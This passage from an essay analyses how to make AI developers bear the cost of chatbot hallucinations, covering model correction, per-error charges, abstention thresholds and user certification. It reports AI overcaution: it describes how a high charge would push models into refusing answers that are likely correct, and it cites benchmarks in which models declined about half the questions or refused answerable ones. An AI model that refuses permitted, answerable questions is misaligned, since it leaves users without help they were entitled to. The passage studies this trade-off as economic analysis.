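Correcting a model is also harder than correcting a web page. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, note that a model may keep repeating personal information after the person has removed it from the web. Researchers are working on ways to edit particular facts in a model or find the parts that relate to personal data. Another method, differential privacy, limits what a model can reveal about any one person but can make the model less accurate.

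Someone also has to decide which complaints are justified. A dishonest business could report true criticism as a confabulation, and a developer penalized for ignoring complaints but not for deleting true statements would be tempted to delete the criticism. A workable rule would require the business to provide evidence, such as the restaurant's actual menu, and let the developer refuse if its sources supported the answer.

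### Charging developers for each error

Of these remedies, only a charge per error directly adds the third party's loss to the developer's calculation. If the charge equals *e*, a developer that already accounts for its users' gains and losses will raise the threshold from 50 to 75 per cent in the first example. The developer also pays less if it reduces errors in other ways, such as adding knowledge or checking titles, so it can choose the cheapest method.

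A model that abstains when it is unsure also withholds useful answers. Consider 100 answers that are each 60 per cent likely to be right. If the model abstains on all of them, its users lose 60 right answers and avoid 40 wrong ones, so they are 20 units worse off. Third parties are 80 units better off. The change is worthwhile overall, but users would notice the missing answers and probably wouldn't notice the time librarians saved.

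Setting the charge too high would do harm. If the government set it at 8 when the true external cost was 2, the threshold would rise to 90 per cent. The model would then withhold answers that were 80 per cent likely to be right, even though each would have been worth 0.2 to society as a whole. Since nobody has measured *e* properly, a mistake of this size is quite possible.

Tests of older models show that too much caution is a risk. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions. In a 50-item test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructing GPT-4o to abstain when evidence was missing eliminated its hallucinations, but it also refused 10 per cent of the questions it could have answered.

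A model that abstains can still help the user. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the model explains how to find reliable information. A chatbot that can't confirm a novel exists could suggest searching WorldCat and link to it. If it only told people to ask a librarian, librarians would still have to do the work.

### Making users certify that they checked

Courts already require a form of certification from anyone who signs a filing, and libraries or journals could ask for something similar. This would change the user's incentives but not, at least at first, the developer's. If a false certificate adds a loss of 2 to the user's original loss of 1, *c* rises to 3 and the user's threshold becomes 75 per cent, the same as society's in the first example. Users would then have a reason to prefer a more cautious chatbot, which would give developers who wanted to keep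 those users a reason to build one.

Asking people whether they used AI is unreliable without a real penalty, because they can lie, as many apparently did when the curl project asked. A library could refuse further search requests from someone who had submitted several for invented items, but it would be unlikely to fine a reader for being wrong about a novel.

Certification also takes time from people who have done nothing wrong, and if few of the requested novels are invented, readers will spend more time checking than librarians save. Certification is much easier to justify for court filings, where a single invented precedent can cost the other side thousands of dollars. A pizzeria can't use certification because customers don't sign anything before asking for a discount.
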